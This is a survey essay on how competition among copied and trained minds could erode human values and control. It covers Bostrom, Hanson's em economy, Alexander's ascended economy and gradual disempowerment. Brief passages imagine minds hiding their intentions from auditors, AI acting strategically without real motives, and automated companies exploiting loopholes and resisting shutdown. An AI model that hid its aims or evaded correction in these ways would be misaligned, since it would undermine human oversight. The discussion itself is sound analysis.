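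Assadi gives a further reason to think the present is unusual. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He thinks this makes them less competitive, yet they haven't lost out to other countries. Technology changes so quickly that the conditions that make a practice wasteful disappear before selection can weed it out. If technical progress slowed or stopped, selection would have enough time. Assadi admits that Malthusian forecasters have been badly wrong before. Bostrom's version depends on a technology that does not exist, so today's low birth rates and rising wages are little evidence for or against it.

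### Art as a costly signal

People's ancestors in the Pleistocene already did many of the useless things people do now, at a time when selection had not fallen behind, so disequilibrium cannot explain them all. Biologists have another explanation, which offers some hope for art. A peacock's tail is hard to grow and carry, and only a fit bird can manage one, so a peahen that likes big tails gets a fit mate. The tail is a trustworthy signal because it is wasteful. An orchestra or a moon landing may likewise prove that whoever paid for it has resources to spare. If so, competitors would go on paying for splendid things to show their strength.

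Bostrom makes three replies. First, much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which emulations would not need in order to reproduce. Second, advanced minds would probably have more efficient ways to prove their quality. Banks already judge loan applicants by their account statements instead of their watches, and future auditors might inspect a mind directly. Third, an extravagant display can be worthless in itself. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in north-western America, rival chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of wealth. The displays of future minds might be as beautiful as a nightingale's song, or equally they might be as unappealing as a toad's croak.

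His point about auditing holds only if auditors can trust what they find. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote disarmament inspection code that cheated but looked honest to expert judges. The winning program could pass off an object containing very little fissile material as a nuclear weapon. If minds could hide their intentions in software that well, displays that take many resources to produce might remain better evidence. But the displays would not have to be beautiful, and the receiver would only need to be able to measure the resources spent on them. Two trading programs could exchange magnificent patterns to prove their wealth without anyone enjoying them.

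### Could competition produce something worth having?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel expects competition to last but is more hopeful about its results. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he responds to Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia*, which imagines technology so advanced that people can have almost anything immediately and risk having nothing left to strive for. He doubts that such a world would last. Evolution requires only inherited differences that affect how fast things reproduce. The first AI system that copied itself and passed on a stable design would start a lineage, and minds with no interest in reproducing would have to compete with its descendants for a finite supply of energy. Schwitzgebel thinks selection might favour artistic taste, loyalty or benevolence, and that superintelligent minds might work together on vast and beautiful projects.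 They would also have something difficult and important to do.

Beren Millidge made a related point in his keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025. He argued that human values are not arbitrary, because they came out of the same Malthusian competition that produced the rest of life's complexity, and that competition has therefore created at least one species that loves music.

These are good reasons to think that selection can produce valuable things, but it might not do so again among very different competitors. Artistic taste can't evolve through mate choice among competitors that don't mate. Human motives also evolved in animals that could not work out what was good for them in the long run. A young animal that would benefit from play won't play unless it enjoys it. A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values* argues that a sufficiently capable AI could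 calculate when playful, curious or angry behaviour would be useful and behave that way for strategic reasons. It could also keep its promises to a partner for strategic reasons, without any friendship.

Bostrom's auditors might help here, because if minds could read one another's motives, a partner who stays loyal out of affection might win more trust than one who keeps recalculating whether to stay. But the other party needs only a reliable commitment, and a program could supply that without affection.

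Alexander imagines a stranger possibility, an economy of tiny, fast agents that have lost everything except productivity. Their behaviour would be so regular that from outside it would look like a new kind of physics. Patterns might form in it, as business cycles do in the human economy, and some might copy themselves. These could evolve, as life did from chemistry, until one became intelligent. This could happen without any agent doing anything unproductive, just as a cat can exist without any of its molecules breaking the laws of chemistry.

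Alexander warns at the top of the post that it degenerates into "total crackpottery", and he offers the idea as a very faint hope. Bostrom's argument about companies is also an objection to the idea. An intricate pattern of economic activity has value of its own only if it is conscious, and nobody knows whether such a pattern could be. Alexander adds that the new beings might also compete until they too had lost everything else. Even if they didn't, everyone who had hoped to prevent the loss would be long gone.

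### A shrinking share of a growing fortune

Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which fitness-maximising agents could outcompete eudaemonic ones. The fitness-maximising agents could take the eudaemonic agents' resources until the eudaemonic agents died out, as usually happens when one kind of organism outcompetes another. Or the eudaemonic agents could survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth fell steadily.

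Suppose humans start with 90 per cent of all wealth and machine-run funds with 10 per cent. All wealth earns 10 per cent a year. Humans spend 4 per cent of their wealth each year, so it grows at 6 per cent. The funds spend nothing, so their wealth grows at the full 10 per cent. The last two columns of the table show what happens if humans spend only 1 per cent.

| Year | Human wealth, spending 4% (start = 1) | Human share | Human wealth, spending 1% (start = 1) | Human share |
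|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% | 1 | 90% |
| 50 | 18 | 58.5% | 74 | 85% |
| 100 | 339 | 18% | 5,529 | 78% |
| 200 | 115,000 | 0.5% | 31 million | 59% |

At the higher rate of spending, the funds overtake humans after about 59 years, when humans are more than thirty times as rich as when they started. After a century humans are 339 times as rich, and if their number has not changed, the average person spends 339 times as much on music, gardens and dinners. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, makes the same point against his picture of humans scraping by on their savings. It argues that humans who own capital should do very well as long as they keep most of their property and their population does not grow too fast.

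This outcome has no obvious victim, but Bostrom still calls it a disaster because of its opportunity cost. The fitness-maximisers use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have used for better purposes. Strict property law might protect what humans already own, but nobody owns the rest of the universe, and the more efficient agents would get to most of it first.

Someone who thinks an outcome is bad only if it is bad for some existing person will reject this answer, because the people in the example are extremely rich and those who might have lived flourishing lives in distant galaxies never exist. Someone who thinks more good lives make the universe better will agree with Bostrom that the loss is enormous. The answer also assumes that eudaemonic agents would have had the resources if the machines had not taken them. Bostrom accepts that unconscious robots that own property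 could leave eudaemonic agents better off by adding to total wealth. In the example, if humans could earn only 3 per cent without the machines and still spent 4 per cent, after a century they would have about a third of what they started with.

A more practical reply is that humans can spend less, as the right-hand side of the table shows. If they spend 1 per cent instead of 4, they still own most of the world after two centuries. They have less to enjoy at first, but after about fifty years they spend more in absolute terms than they would have at 4 per cent. McCluskey suggests taking this idea to its limit by working hard until every useful atom nearby has become computing hardware and the best possible set of probes has left for the rest of the universe, and then devoting all local resources to fun. Carlsmith describes the general principle, which AI researchers call the strategy-stealing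 assumption. The assumption is that an agent that wants resources for a good purpose can do whatever a ruthless agent does to obtain them, and differ only in how it spends them at the end.

This works only if the savers still want to have fun when the time comes. Keeping the capacity for fun is also a burden, and even a small burden matters when generations are short. Suppose a generation lasts a day, and minds that keep a sense of fun leave 0.1 per cent fewer copies per generation than minds that don't. If the two kinds begin in equal numbers, the minds without a sense of fun will outnumber the others by about 22,000 to one after 10,000 days, or about 27 years. *Ems Evolve* acknowledges this problem, although McCluskey hopes that competitors could agree to bear so small a burden together.

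Growth also has a limit. At 10 per cent a year, the machine funds would be 190 million times their original size after two centuries, and Bostrom notes that even expansion at the speed of light would not let resources keep pace with exponential growth. Returns must eventually fall. If they fell to 2 per cent while humans went on spending 4 per cent of their wealth a year, human wealth would halve roughly every 34 years. Humans would then be losing wealth in absolute terms, not just as a share of the total, and would be heading towards having nothing unless they cut their spending.

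### Why buyers would not protect what they value

Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market would provide too little eudaemonic life, even if people want such life to continue and might therefore pay for it.

The most obvious is theft. Powerful agents that care only about growth could seize property outright or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but because they are less productive, Bostrom expects them to lose more property than they gain. A group with half a per cent of the world's wealth would be poorly placed to resist.

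Values can also drift. Suppose that in each generation 1 per cent of eudaemonic agents, or of their descendants, lose interest in anything but work, and none change back. After a hundred generations, about 37 per cent of the line would still be eudaemonic, even if nobody had outcompeted them. Bostrom suggests that an emulation could guard against this by copying itself before any alteration and giving the copy the power to reverse it. This would help those who wanted to stay as they were, but wouldn't affect people who were happy to give up leisure from the start.

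The remaining reason is that the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good, meaning that everyone who cares about it benefits whether or not they paid for it. A million people might all want music and friendship to exist in the distant future. But each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference and spends the money on something else, so music and friendship disappear.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) shows how large this failure could be. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with happy civilisations that everyone values a little. Each person values simulations of himself a thousand times as much as the civilisations, so acting alone, everyone makes simulations. If they all switched to civilisations, each would get a million times as much of something he values a thousandth as much,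 and would be a thousand times better off by his own standards. But each would do better still if all the others switched and he did not. The researchers had hoped that superintelligent negotiators could solve this problem with voluntary contracts, but found the problem surprisingly hard to escape. People might even alter their own minds so that they no longer valued the shared good and had no reason to contribute to it.

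### Taxing some ways of life and supporting others

Bostrom considers preventing fitness-maximising agents from arising. Error-checking could prevent accidental changes in copied minds, but people also change as they learn and experiment, so prevention might require a completely static society. And some people alive today would copy themselves and give up leisure as soon as they could, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

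He prefers to change what succeeds. A ban on outsourcing would be crude, because outsourcing is the best way to do many jobs. Taxing outsourcing and subsidizing eudaemonic minds would keep outsourcing in use wherever it brought the greatest returns and pay for less efficient ways of life. He wants to stop other agents from reducing the total resources available to eudaemonic ones, but not to eliminate them, since many would be useful.

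Suppose a state in the example introduces the tax when humans and machine-run funds each own half of all wealth. A yearly tax of 2 per cent on the funds' wealth, paid to humans, is enough to hold the shares steady. The funds' wealth then grows at 8 per cent a year instead of 10, and human wealth also grows at 8 per cent, even though humans still spend 4 per cent of it.

If a neighbouring state of equal size contained only funds, which spend nothing and grow at 10 per cent, after a century it would be more than six times as rich as the state with the tax. Bostrom says selection would then operate between states instead of between individuals. States that favoured eudaemonic life would fall behind until they became marginal, disappeared or gave up the policy. Their governments might foresee this and cut the subsidies long before any neighbour threatened them.

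Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, so that nobody outside it can outcompete it. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, an alliance of leading powers or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced. It might interfere very little in daily life as long as it could step in when something threatened its basic rules. Bostrom warns that it might also turn out to be a permanent oppressive regime.

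Forethought's calculations suggest that the form a singleton takes matters a great deal. In one model, $100 trillion is available and people value simulations of themselves five billion times as much as a good that everyone shares. A single ruler spends $400 on personal comforts, the rest on simulations, and nothing on the shared good. If ten billion people hold equal wealth and can coordinate, for example by voting for a tax, they spend $99 trillion on the shared good. Forethought notes that other plausible preferences give different results. Still, a singleton run by one person would remove the competition Bostrom fears without necessarily producing the future he wants.

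### Other ways to escape competition

Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He argues that this has happened before. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers usually won fights over territory, and over thousands of years almost everyone became a farmer. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than the people they displaced. Nobody had chosen this change, and nobody could have stopped it. Assadi does not say that every unchosen future is bad, since competition also did much to create today's world, which contains many good things.

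He thinks Bostrom's singleton is one of three possible ways out. The others are strong agreements between independent powers and a strong defensive advantage, which would let a community ignore competitors that couldn't conquer it. For example, some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers could not reach them.

If an evolutionary future is unavoidable without any of the three safeguards, its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose someone gives a 60 per cent chance that there will be no world government, a 70 per cent chance that strong agreements will then be missing too, and a 50 per cent chance that defence will not help either. The chance that all three are missing is then 21 per cent. Getting it below 1 per cent takes about 80 per cent confidence in each safeguard, assuming that the earlier ones have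 failed. That confidence may be hard to justify for agreements, because whatever prevented a world government would probably also make them harder to reach.

Small groups can manage without a ruler. The fishermen of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along one place each day. They watched one another, with no outside authority. The best global example is the agreement to phase out CFCs, chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. McCluskey thinks such successes require wide agreement about what is valuable and how to measure it, and easy ways to catch cheats. Both conditions are hard to meet when the thing valued is consciousness or fun. An authority would have to inspect almost any piece of software and understand it too well to be misled by its owner.

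Enforcement might not have to be perfect. McCluskey suggests letting violators control 1 or 2 per cent of the universe and suppressing them only when they become common, much as most laws keep crime to a tolerable level without eliminating it. He thinks this could work against small changes to existing minds, which would bring small advantages and spread slowly. It would fail if copying a brain into a computer destroyed consciousness, because the copies would multiply too quickly for anyone to wait until they became common.

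Agreements also work only if the parties want the competition to stop. Two countries in an arms race would both rather spend the money on something else, so a treaty can help both. Carlsmith contrasts such countries with what he calls locusts, agents that want only to consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Nobody who wanted to use the galaxy could copy that strategy without destroying what they wanted, and the locust would gain nothing by agreeing to slow down. Only force or a good defence would work against such an agent. One reader commenting on Carlsmith's talk guessed that doing nothing about locusts would reduce the expected value of the future by about 20 per cent, and by more if attackers had the advantage in space. Nobody has the evidence to make a much better guess.

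Bostrom's account of a war over resources is less bleak than his conclusion about evolution. He thinks eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximisers would probably both join shifting alliances rather than fight as two opposing sides, and that advanced minds might be able to bind themselves permanently to their allies. Some eudaemonic agents could then bargain for a place in the winning alliance and be safe from then on. He regards such an alliance as a singleton formed in a destructive and dangerous way.

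A world government would bring its own dangers. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state would be unusually stable, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone and its rulers would never see a better way of life elsewhere. A deliberate effort to escape competition may also be less likely to succeed if competition is what shapes history. Assadi suggests that strong agreements between states may be more promising than a world government, although states would still have to find out what people were doing with the software on their own computers.

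## Hanson's economy of copied minds

Robin Hanson accepts most of Bostrom's premises. He expects cheap copying to bring back Malthusian competition and push most minds close to subsistence, but he is much more optimistic about the result. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), and at greater length in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes an economy of emulations, or ems, who are poor and overworked but still fall in love, tease one another and sing together. Humans who never became ems live on its margins as rich pensioners.

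### Why wages fall to the price of a computer

In Hanson's scenario, engineers learn to scan a brain and run a model of it without understanding how it thinks, much as a programmer can move software to a new kind of computer without understanding the software. The model, called an em, can do the scanned person's job, and so can every copy of it.

Hanson's example in 1994 was a contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. She agrees to a copy if the copy would find its life worth living, even if it has to borrow money to buy its hardware. Suppose lawyers earn $200,000 a year, hardware and loan repayments come to $10,000, and she thinks life is worth living on $15,000. She will keep agreeing to copies until contract lawyers' pay has fallen to about $15,000. If another lawyer would accept $12,000, his copies will replace hers. A few people willing to be copied are enough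 to bring this about, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers may end up as copies of one person.

Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of running an em by the time engineers have scanned a thousand people and found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. Ems might work twelve hours a day. Their economy might double every month or so, because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. A typical em would think roughly a thousand times faster than a human, so an era of a year or two would feel like millennia to the ems living in it.

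Humans can't earn a living in this economy, but they can own part of it. Even if a retired woman's investments doubled only every two months, $100,000 would grow to $6.4 million in a year, although her share of the world's wealth would shrink. On Econlib, Caplan described this combination of rich human owners and poor machines as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who argued that growing populations make people richer. The slogan holds only while humans have few children. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that artificial wombs would let some humans multiply quickly too, and their descendants would be as poor as the robots.

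### Love, jokes and hymns on a subsistence wage

Hanson expects ems to stay human because employers would have to choose among whole people. If they made a million copies of the best tax accountant, and that accountant played the cello, every copy would play it too. Engineers could make limited adjustments, but he thinks brains are too complex for anyone to reorganise them usefully, so ems are unlikely to lose any large human capacity. He expects the longest-lasting features to be those that support social life and those that humans share with most other mammals.

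Productive people today tend to be married and religious, so he expects the same of ems. Traditional religions could continue once believers had decided what death and sin mean for a copy. Teams working at their limits would swear, insult and tease, as people in stressful jobs do now. Some ems might suppress their sexual desire, but he expects most to keep wanting romance. A lonely em could find company with a copy of someone who had let anyone run their mind for free.

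Hanson lists art with sex and parenting among the inclinations most likely to shrink. In an interview on Conversations with Tyler, he described art as roughly "impressive things that are hard to do" without much other purpose, and he expects ems to show off less than people do because they are poorer and know one another better. Yet he also predicts virtual worlds of spectacular beauty. The two predictions are compatible because very few artists could supply plenty of art for everyone. Once a designer has spent a year on a virtual cathedral, a billion ems can use it for little more than the price of running it.

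Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em* describes an employer who keeps one em permanently on holiday. Every morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, has them work for a day and then deletes them. Each copy remembers a life of almost unbroken holidays and works cheerfully. Hanson thinks such ems would regard deletion much as people regard forgetting a party because they drank too much. But only one of every 1,001 days these ems live through is a holiday. Whether this economy is rich in leisure or has almost none therefore depends on whether one cares about what ems remember or how they spend their time.

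In Hanson's 1994 paper, selection favours whatever brings a line of copies the best long-term return. That can include rest and company, so Hanson did not expect ems to become as poor as possible. Selection does remove "frills" that don't pay for themselves. Pleasures therefore survive if they make workers more productive or if removing them would damage something useful. Hanson's optimism depends heavily on how hard such pleasures are to remove.

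### The dream time

Hanson thinks most people who will ever live will have to justify their pleasures in this way, and that today's rich countries are the exception. In *This is the Dream Time*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, he imagines income doubling only once a century. After a million years it would have grown by a factor of about 10^3000, while the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. So income growth must slow down, and the population of groups that have many children will eventually grow faster than income unless a strong central authority stops them. He concludes that most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence.

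Until then, people can hold idle and mistaken beliefs because their wealth protects them from the consequences. Hanson's examples include medicine that doesn't make people healthier, education that doesn't make them more productive, and having far fewer children than they could support. He calls our period the "dreamtime", a name borrowed from Aboriginal Australian mythology, and expects later generations to set their grandest stories in it.

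The *Introduction* to The Age of Em supports this with a history of human values. Foragers spent much of their time on music, dancing, art and stories. Farmers lived near subsistence, worked harder, played less, and had stricter religions and more rigid classes. As industry made people rich, their tastes drifted back towards those of foragers, and Hanson expects poverty to make ems more like farmers. The farmers' example is fairly encouraging, since ten thousand years of poverty did not end songs or love affairs, but farmers' brains could not be edited, as ems' might be.

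The arithmetic shows that growth can't continue at today's pace for a million years, but it doesn't follow that population must catch up with income. One reader of the essay replied that rulers would restrict reproduction wherever it caused them trouble, so parts of the universe might stay rich.

Hanson has since revised the argument. The original essay said that our poor descendants would be "basically happy". Fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, he admitted that he had not thought much about how hard and painful the return to adaptive behaviour might be. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he thinks it likely that our civilisation will fall and be replaced by much less forager-like ones, perhaps built by descendants of the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews). On this account, human birth rates could end the dream time without any ems.

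### Would anyone rob the retired?

Humans who do no work, own a great deal and think a thousand times more slowly than ems look easy to rob. In 1994 Hanson answered this worry by imagining that short people revolted tonight and killed all the tall people. They might well succeed, but they know that blond people could be the victims next week and that nobody can tell where the killing would stop. Some of their best friends are also tall. Similarly, an em with savings who helps seize human property helps establish that the strong may take what they like, and he could be the next victim. The book adds that the weak may be safe if they use the same institutions that the strong use to keep the peace among themselves.

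Retired ems would make this protection stronger. Hanson expects an em's mind to become inflexible after a few centuries, so that it can no longer compete and has to retire. It can retire very cheaply by running more slowly. In Alexander's example, an em costs $100 a year to run at full speed and has saved $10, which earns 1 per cent a year. The ten cents of interest is enough to run it indefinitely at a thousandth of full speed. Such an em is slow, idle and dependent on its investments, just as a retired human is. Working ems would therefore have a reason not to vote to rob slow investors, because they would later become slow investors themselves.

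This reasoning is weaker when the law can clearly define the victims. Henry VIII seized the land of the English monasteries between 1536 and 1541 and sold much of it to private buyers. Other landowners' titles did not become worthless, and the buyers now had good reason to want secure property. Ems could likewise pass a law that seizes property only from biological humans, a group that no em is likely to join.

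Hanson conceded in 1994 that groups which live apart, such as neighbouring nations or segregated classes, fight. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people, and warned against taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. But *The Age of Em* places humans far from the em cities, and the difference in thinking speed would separate the two groups further. A remark that takes a human one minute would seem to last nearly 17 hours to an em thinking a thousand times faster. Few ems would count a human among their best friends, and Hanson expects them to feel gratitude towards humans but not respect.

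Humans would also have very little political power. Hanson thinks that one vote per em would work badly and that votes weighted by speed might work better. A human would then have a thousandth of a typical em's vote. Eight billion humans among a trillion ems would cast about one vote in 125,000. They would have to rely on the ems' lasting reluctance to set a dangerous precedent. Two calendar years would feel like 2,000 years to a typical em, and hardly any family today still holds what its ancestors owned 2,000 years ago.

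People without property are in more immediate trouble. Hanson advised readers to move their wealth out of their own labour in good time, for instance by trading fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. For those who lose out anyway, he suggested that governments tax uploads and copies instead of banning them. He admitted in a footnote that, per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich, so an em on a subsistence wage could understandably object. The book covers such problems only briefly, and Caplan estimated on Econlib (2016) that about 2 per cent of it concerns biological humans.

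Alexander agrees with Hanson that ordinary humans could survive for a while by living on their investments, perhaps in enclaves like those of the Amish. His main objection concerns the ems.

### Editing the workers

Hanson's argument assumes that the brain is too complicated to redesign. Alexander replies that psychiatric drugs already change minds that nobody fully understands. An em has no body for a drug to harm, so engineers could imitate the drug's effect in a single region of the brain, test it on thousands of copies and restore a saved version if something went wrong. He expects engineers to remove sexual desire almost at once, since some antidepressants already suppress it. Stimulants would follow, with a larger dose for any em whose thoughts wandered to philosophy. An employer who controlled the reward centre of an em's brain could make the em want only to do its current task.

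Hanson allows for a thousand useful adjustments and agrees that they may weaken some inclinations. He takes comfort that the underlying capacities would survive. But if an em is able to fall in love and never feels inclined to, it adds no more love to the world than an em that can't.

Competition would also make such changes hard to refuse. Suppose an em earns $110 for every $100 its hardware costs. If rivals on a stimulant produce 20 per cent more for the same pay, the price of the work falls and the em's earnings drop to about $92. That no longer covers its hardware, so the em must accept the stimulant or stop running.

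McCluskey wrote *Ems Evolve*, on his blog Bayesian Investor, partly in reply to Alexander. He argues that the problem has little to do with ems in particular. It arises wherever no central authority can enforce rules, and biological evolution could produce the same losses more slowly, so avoiding emulation would only postpone them. He also distinguishes losses that happen in one step from losses that happen in many. If everyone could see that a single change destroyed consciousness, they would at least know what to prevent. It is harder to resist a long series of bargains, each of which trades a millionth of what a person cares about for twice as much of the rest.

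McCluskey hopes that edited minds would spread slowly enough for others to react. That seems reasonable for small adjustments to taste, but a stimulant that raised output by a fifth would spread too quickly.

He also suspects that people may care less about these qualities than they claim. People who feared that cameras would steal their souls tended to forget the danger once cameras became useful to them. If ems give up some human quality as soon as it becomes inconvenient, perhaps it never mattered much to them. But this inference works only when the choice is free. An em that gives up music because it otherwise can't pay for its hardware has shown only that it prefers existing without music to not existing.

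Hanson asks readers to look at the em world from its residents' point of view before rejecting it, and he thinks most ems would find it good to be an em. Alexander admits that a world of people happy to work eighteen hours a day is hard to reject on utilitarian grounds. He replies that *Brave New World* also has low crime and full employment, and that people may defend their own values even if they are provincial. The ems' approval is weak evidence that their lives are good. In Hanson's 1994 paper, lenders look for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because they are the most likely to repay. A population selected for accepting its life would probably approve of that life whatever it lacked.

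### Trained machines instead of copied people

Hanson assumed that ordinary AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he said he had asked veteran AI researchers how far their field had come in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way, which implied a wait of two to four centuries. McCluskey's review, *The Age of Em* (Bayesian Investor, 2016), called the related assumption that human-level intelligence is hard to understand one of the most uncertain in the book. Alexander objected that larger surveys of AI researchers gave estimates of less than fifty years. He added that engineers had built aeroplanes without copying birds, while brain emulators were still struggling to reproduce a worm. He was right about which would come first, since trained AI systems now do a good deal of paid mental work and nobody has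 emulated a human brain.

The economics of copying applies to trained systems at least as well as to ems. A company can run another copy of a trained system for the price of the computing, without persuading anybody that life is worth living on a low wage. The owners receive everything the system earns beyond its running costs. Hanson's prediction that humans would live like pensioners also doesn't depend on ems. He wrote in 1994 that people should prepare for AI by diversifying their assets, as they would for ems. He added that having loyal human-level AIs would be like owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as their owner, and that the owner would have hardly any reason to work except for pleasure.

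Hanson's argument about property applies only in part to trained AI systems. He extended his warning about segregation and slavery to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. But ems respect property partly because they have savings and expect to retire, and a trained system that owns nothing has no savings to protect. If such systems owned property, they would have some reason to avoid setting dangerous precedents, but they would still lack an em's memories of a human life and might never expect to become slow investors.

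The predictions about love, humour and religion depend almost entirely on emulation, which copies whole brains whose useful and useless parts nobody can separate. Trained systems can joke and console because they learn from human writing, but their developers can strengthen or weaken these habits through further training. Such a system may also write good love letters without ever having wanted company.

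In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson lists AI among the dangers he thinks societies have greatly over-regulated. That judgement is easier to accept for ems, who would start with human motives however they were regulated, than for systems whose motives depend on how companies train them.

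## Alexander's ascended economy and gradual disempowerment

Hanson's ems earn wages and spend them, so his economy still has buyers with human tastes. Trained machines may not want anything for themselves, and an economy they run might produce for nobody. When Scott Alexander reviewed *The Age of Em* in 2016, he called this an ascended economy, one that drifts out of human control until it has nothing to do with what people want. Many readers doubted that this could happen, and he answered them at greater length in *Ascended Economy?* on Slate Star Codex.

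### The battery company

Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company exists to make a profit, but the people involved want the profit as a means to something else. He then imagines replacing these people one by one.

| Person | What they want | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor | To improve human life through technology | An algorithm that searches for better designs |
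| Workers | To support their families | Robots |
| Chief executive | A very big yacht | A business-running algorithm |
| Shareholders | A comfortable retirement | An investment fund run by an algorithm |
| Customer, a suburban mother | To drive her child to soccer practice | Trucks that carry raw materials |

If the same thing happened everywhere, automated banks would lend to automated companies that made goods for other automated companies. The economy would build mines, railways and perhaps spaceships, and show all the usual signs of growth. Alexander compares it to a strategy game in which the player mines resources to build weapons to conquer territory with more resources.

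A board that wants profit has good reason to replace the inventor, the workers and the chief executive once machines do their jobs better and for less money. Those people lose their pay, but the company still works for its shareholders and its customer, whom it can't dismiss in the same way. An automated fund that buys the shares pays the old shareholders for them, and the fund's own investors may also be saving for retirement. The mother stops being a customer only if she can no longer afford a car. Profit-seeking explains the top three rows of the table, but the other two need a different explanation.

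### Steel and mining robots

Companies might come to sustain themselves by selling to each other. Alexander imagines a company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment. They could keep trading until they filled the universe with steel and robots, even if nobody else wanted either.

Such a loop can keep going on its own only if it produces at least as much as it uses up. Suppose a robot digs enough ore for 10 tonnes of steel before it wears out, and a new robot takes 8 tonnes to build. Eight robots then produce enough steel for ten, so the loop grows by a quarter with each generation and more than ninefold in ten generations. If a new robot takes 12 tonnes, each generation is smaller than the last, and the loop dies out unless outside customers pay to keep it going. A real loop would also have to supply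 its own electricity, chips and transport. Alexander doesn't know whether a whole economy could form a closed loop like this, though he adds that it would only have to happen once.

A loop that needs no human customers still benefits humans if its human owners take something out of it. In the example, the robots produce a quarter more steel than it takes to replace them, and the shareholders could sell the surplus and spend the money on dinners.

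Alexander also raises an objection to his own scenario. The first companies had no one but people to sell to. Later companies could sell to people or to companies that already did, and so on up the chain. Nobody along the way would want to pay for a pointless loop of companies selling only to each other. People also funded the first companies, so however many companies own shares in one another, humans remain the "stockholders of last resort". Alexander was unsure about this and asked his readers whether it was right. One of them, Graeme, made a similar point about customers. Even if almost everyone became economically useless, the few million extremely rich owners who were left would still want things.

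This argument explains how companies begin, but a company can keep operating after the people it was founded to serve are gone. Moravec's asteroid station, for example, also had human customers until its parent company went bankrupt.

### How the chain could break

Alexander thinks a loop could form by accident. He mentions two bidding algorithms that pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. That loop involved only prices, so it could run without anyone buying the book. A loop in production would use steel and electricity, so somebody would have to keep paying for them, or the loop would have to produce them itself.

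Errors might also build up along the chain. Suppose a hundred companies stand between a mine and the final human customer, and each passes on 99 per cent of what the one before it wanted. Only about 37 per cent of the customer's purpose reaches the mine. But a mill that delivers the wrong steel loses the order, so companies have a reason to correct most such errors. Alexander's own example points to a more serious problem than the number of layers, which is that a company can make money without being useful. People were considering spending millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could exploit tiny signal delays between the two markets. The traders would profit even if nobody else gained anything.

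People might also create machines with goals of their own. A philanthropist could set up an automated charity that funded mathematical research forever. Alexander imagines such a charity supplying 0.1 per cent of the preferences that guide the economy, with humans supplying the rest. He expects these machines to stay marginal because their influence would be limited by their money. But a charity that reinvested nearly everything would accumulate wealth faster than human owners, like the machine-run funds in the earlier shrinking-share example from Bostrom.

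Alexander worries more about automated companies that still have shareholders. A company built to maximise shareholder value might do so in ways that killed the shareholders, because its goal would not include keeping them alive to enjoy the money. Regulators could add rules, but he expects an intelligent enough company to find loopholes. He also thinks such companies would be hard to shut down. A ride-hailing program could take payment in bitcoin and offer part of it to anyone who supplied computing power, so a government would have no office to close.

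He mentions the DAO, a leaderless investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network and allocated money by its members' votes. Within weeks of his post, an attacker drained about a third of the fund's money. Most of the people running the network then agreed to rewrite its records and return the money. They could override the program because it ran on their computers. It would be harder for people to do this if machines ran the network too.

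Alexander did not expect an ascended economy, because he thought a superintelligent machine would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. He presented the scenario as the likely result of Hanson's assumptions without the ems.

### Why institutions have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how a similar outcome could arise without an accidental loop. They argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state through ordinary decisions to use machines that do a job better, even if no machine rebels or suddenly improves.

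"Gradual Disempowerment" calls a social system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep it aligned explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and implicitly because the system can't work without them. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the buyer has earned a wage too. Nobody in this chain has to care about the buyer. In the United States, pay makes up about 60 per cent of national output and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so human work and human wants drive most of the economy.

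States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that wanted a productive workforce had reason to build schools, and it had to consider whether soldiers would obey an order to fire on a crowd. Culture has also depended on people to pass it on. An idea could spread while harming its believers, but if it destroyed whole communities, nobody was left in them to pass it on.

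If machines take over these roles, people might face relative disempowerment, where they may live better than today but have less and less influence on what happens. They might instead face absolute disempowerment, where they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are rich, but most activity serves the machines' own operations | People can't afford enough land, energy or food |
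| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins | People can't follow the culture around them, or machine-run movements use them |
| State | Elections continue, but machines draft and carry out most policy | The state treats people as a nuisance to manage |

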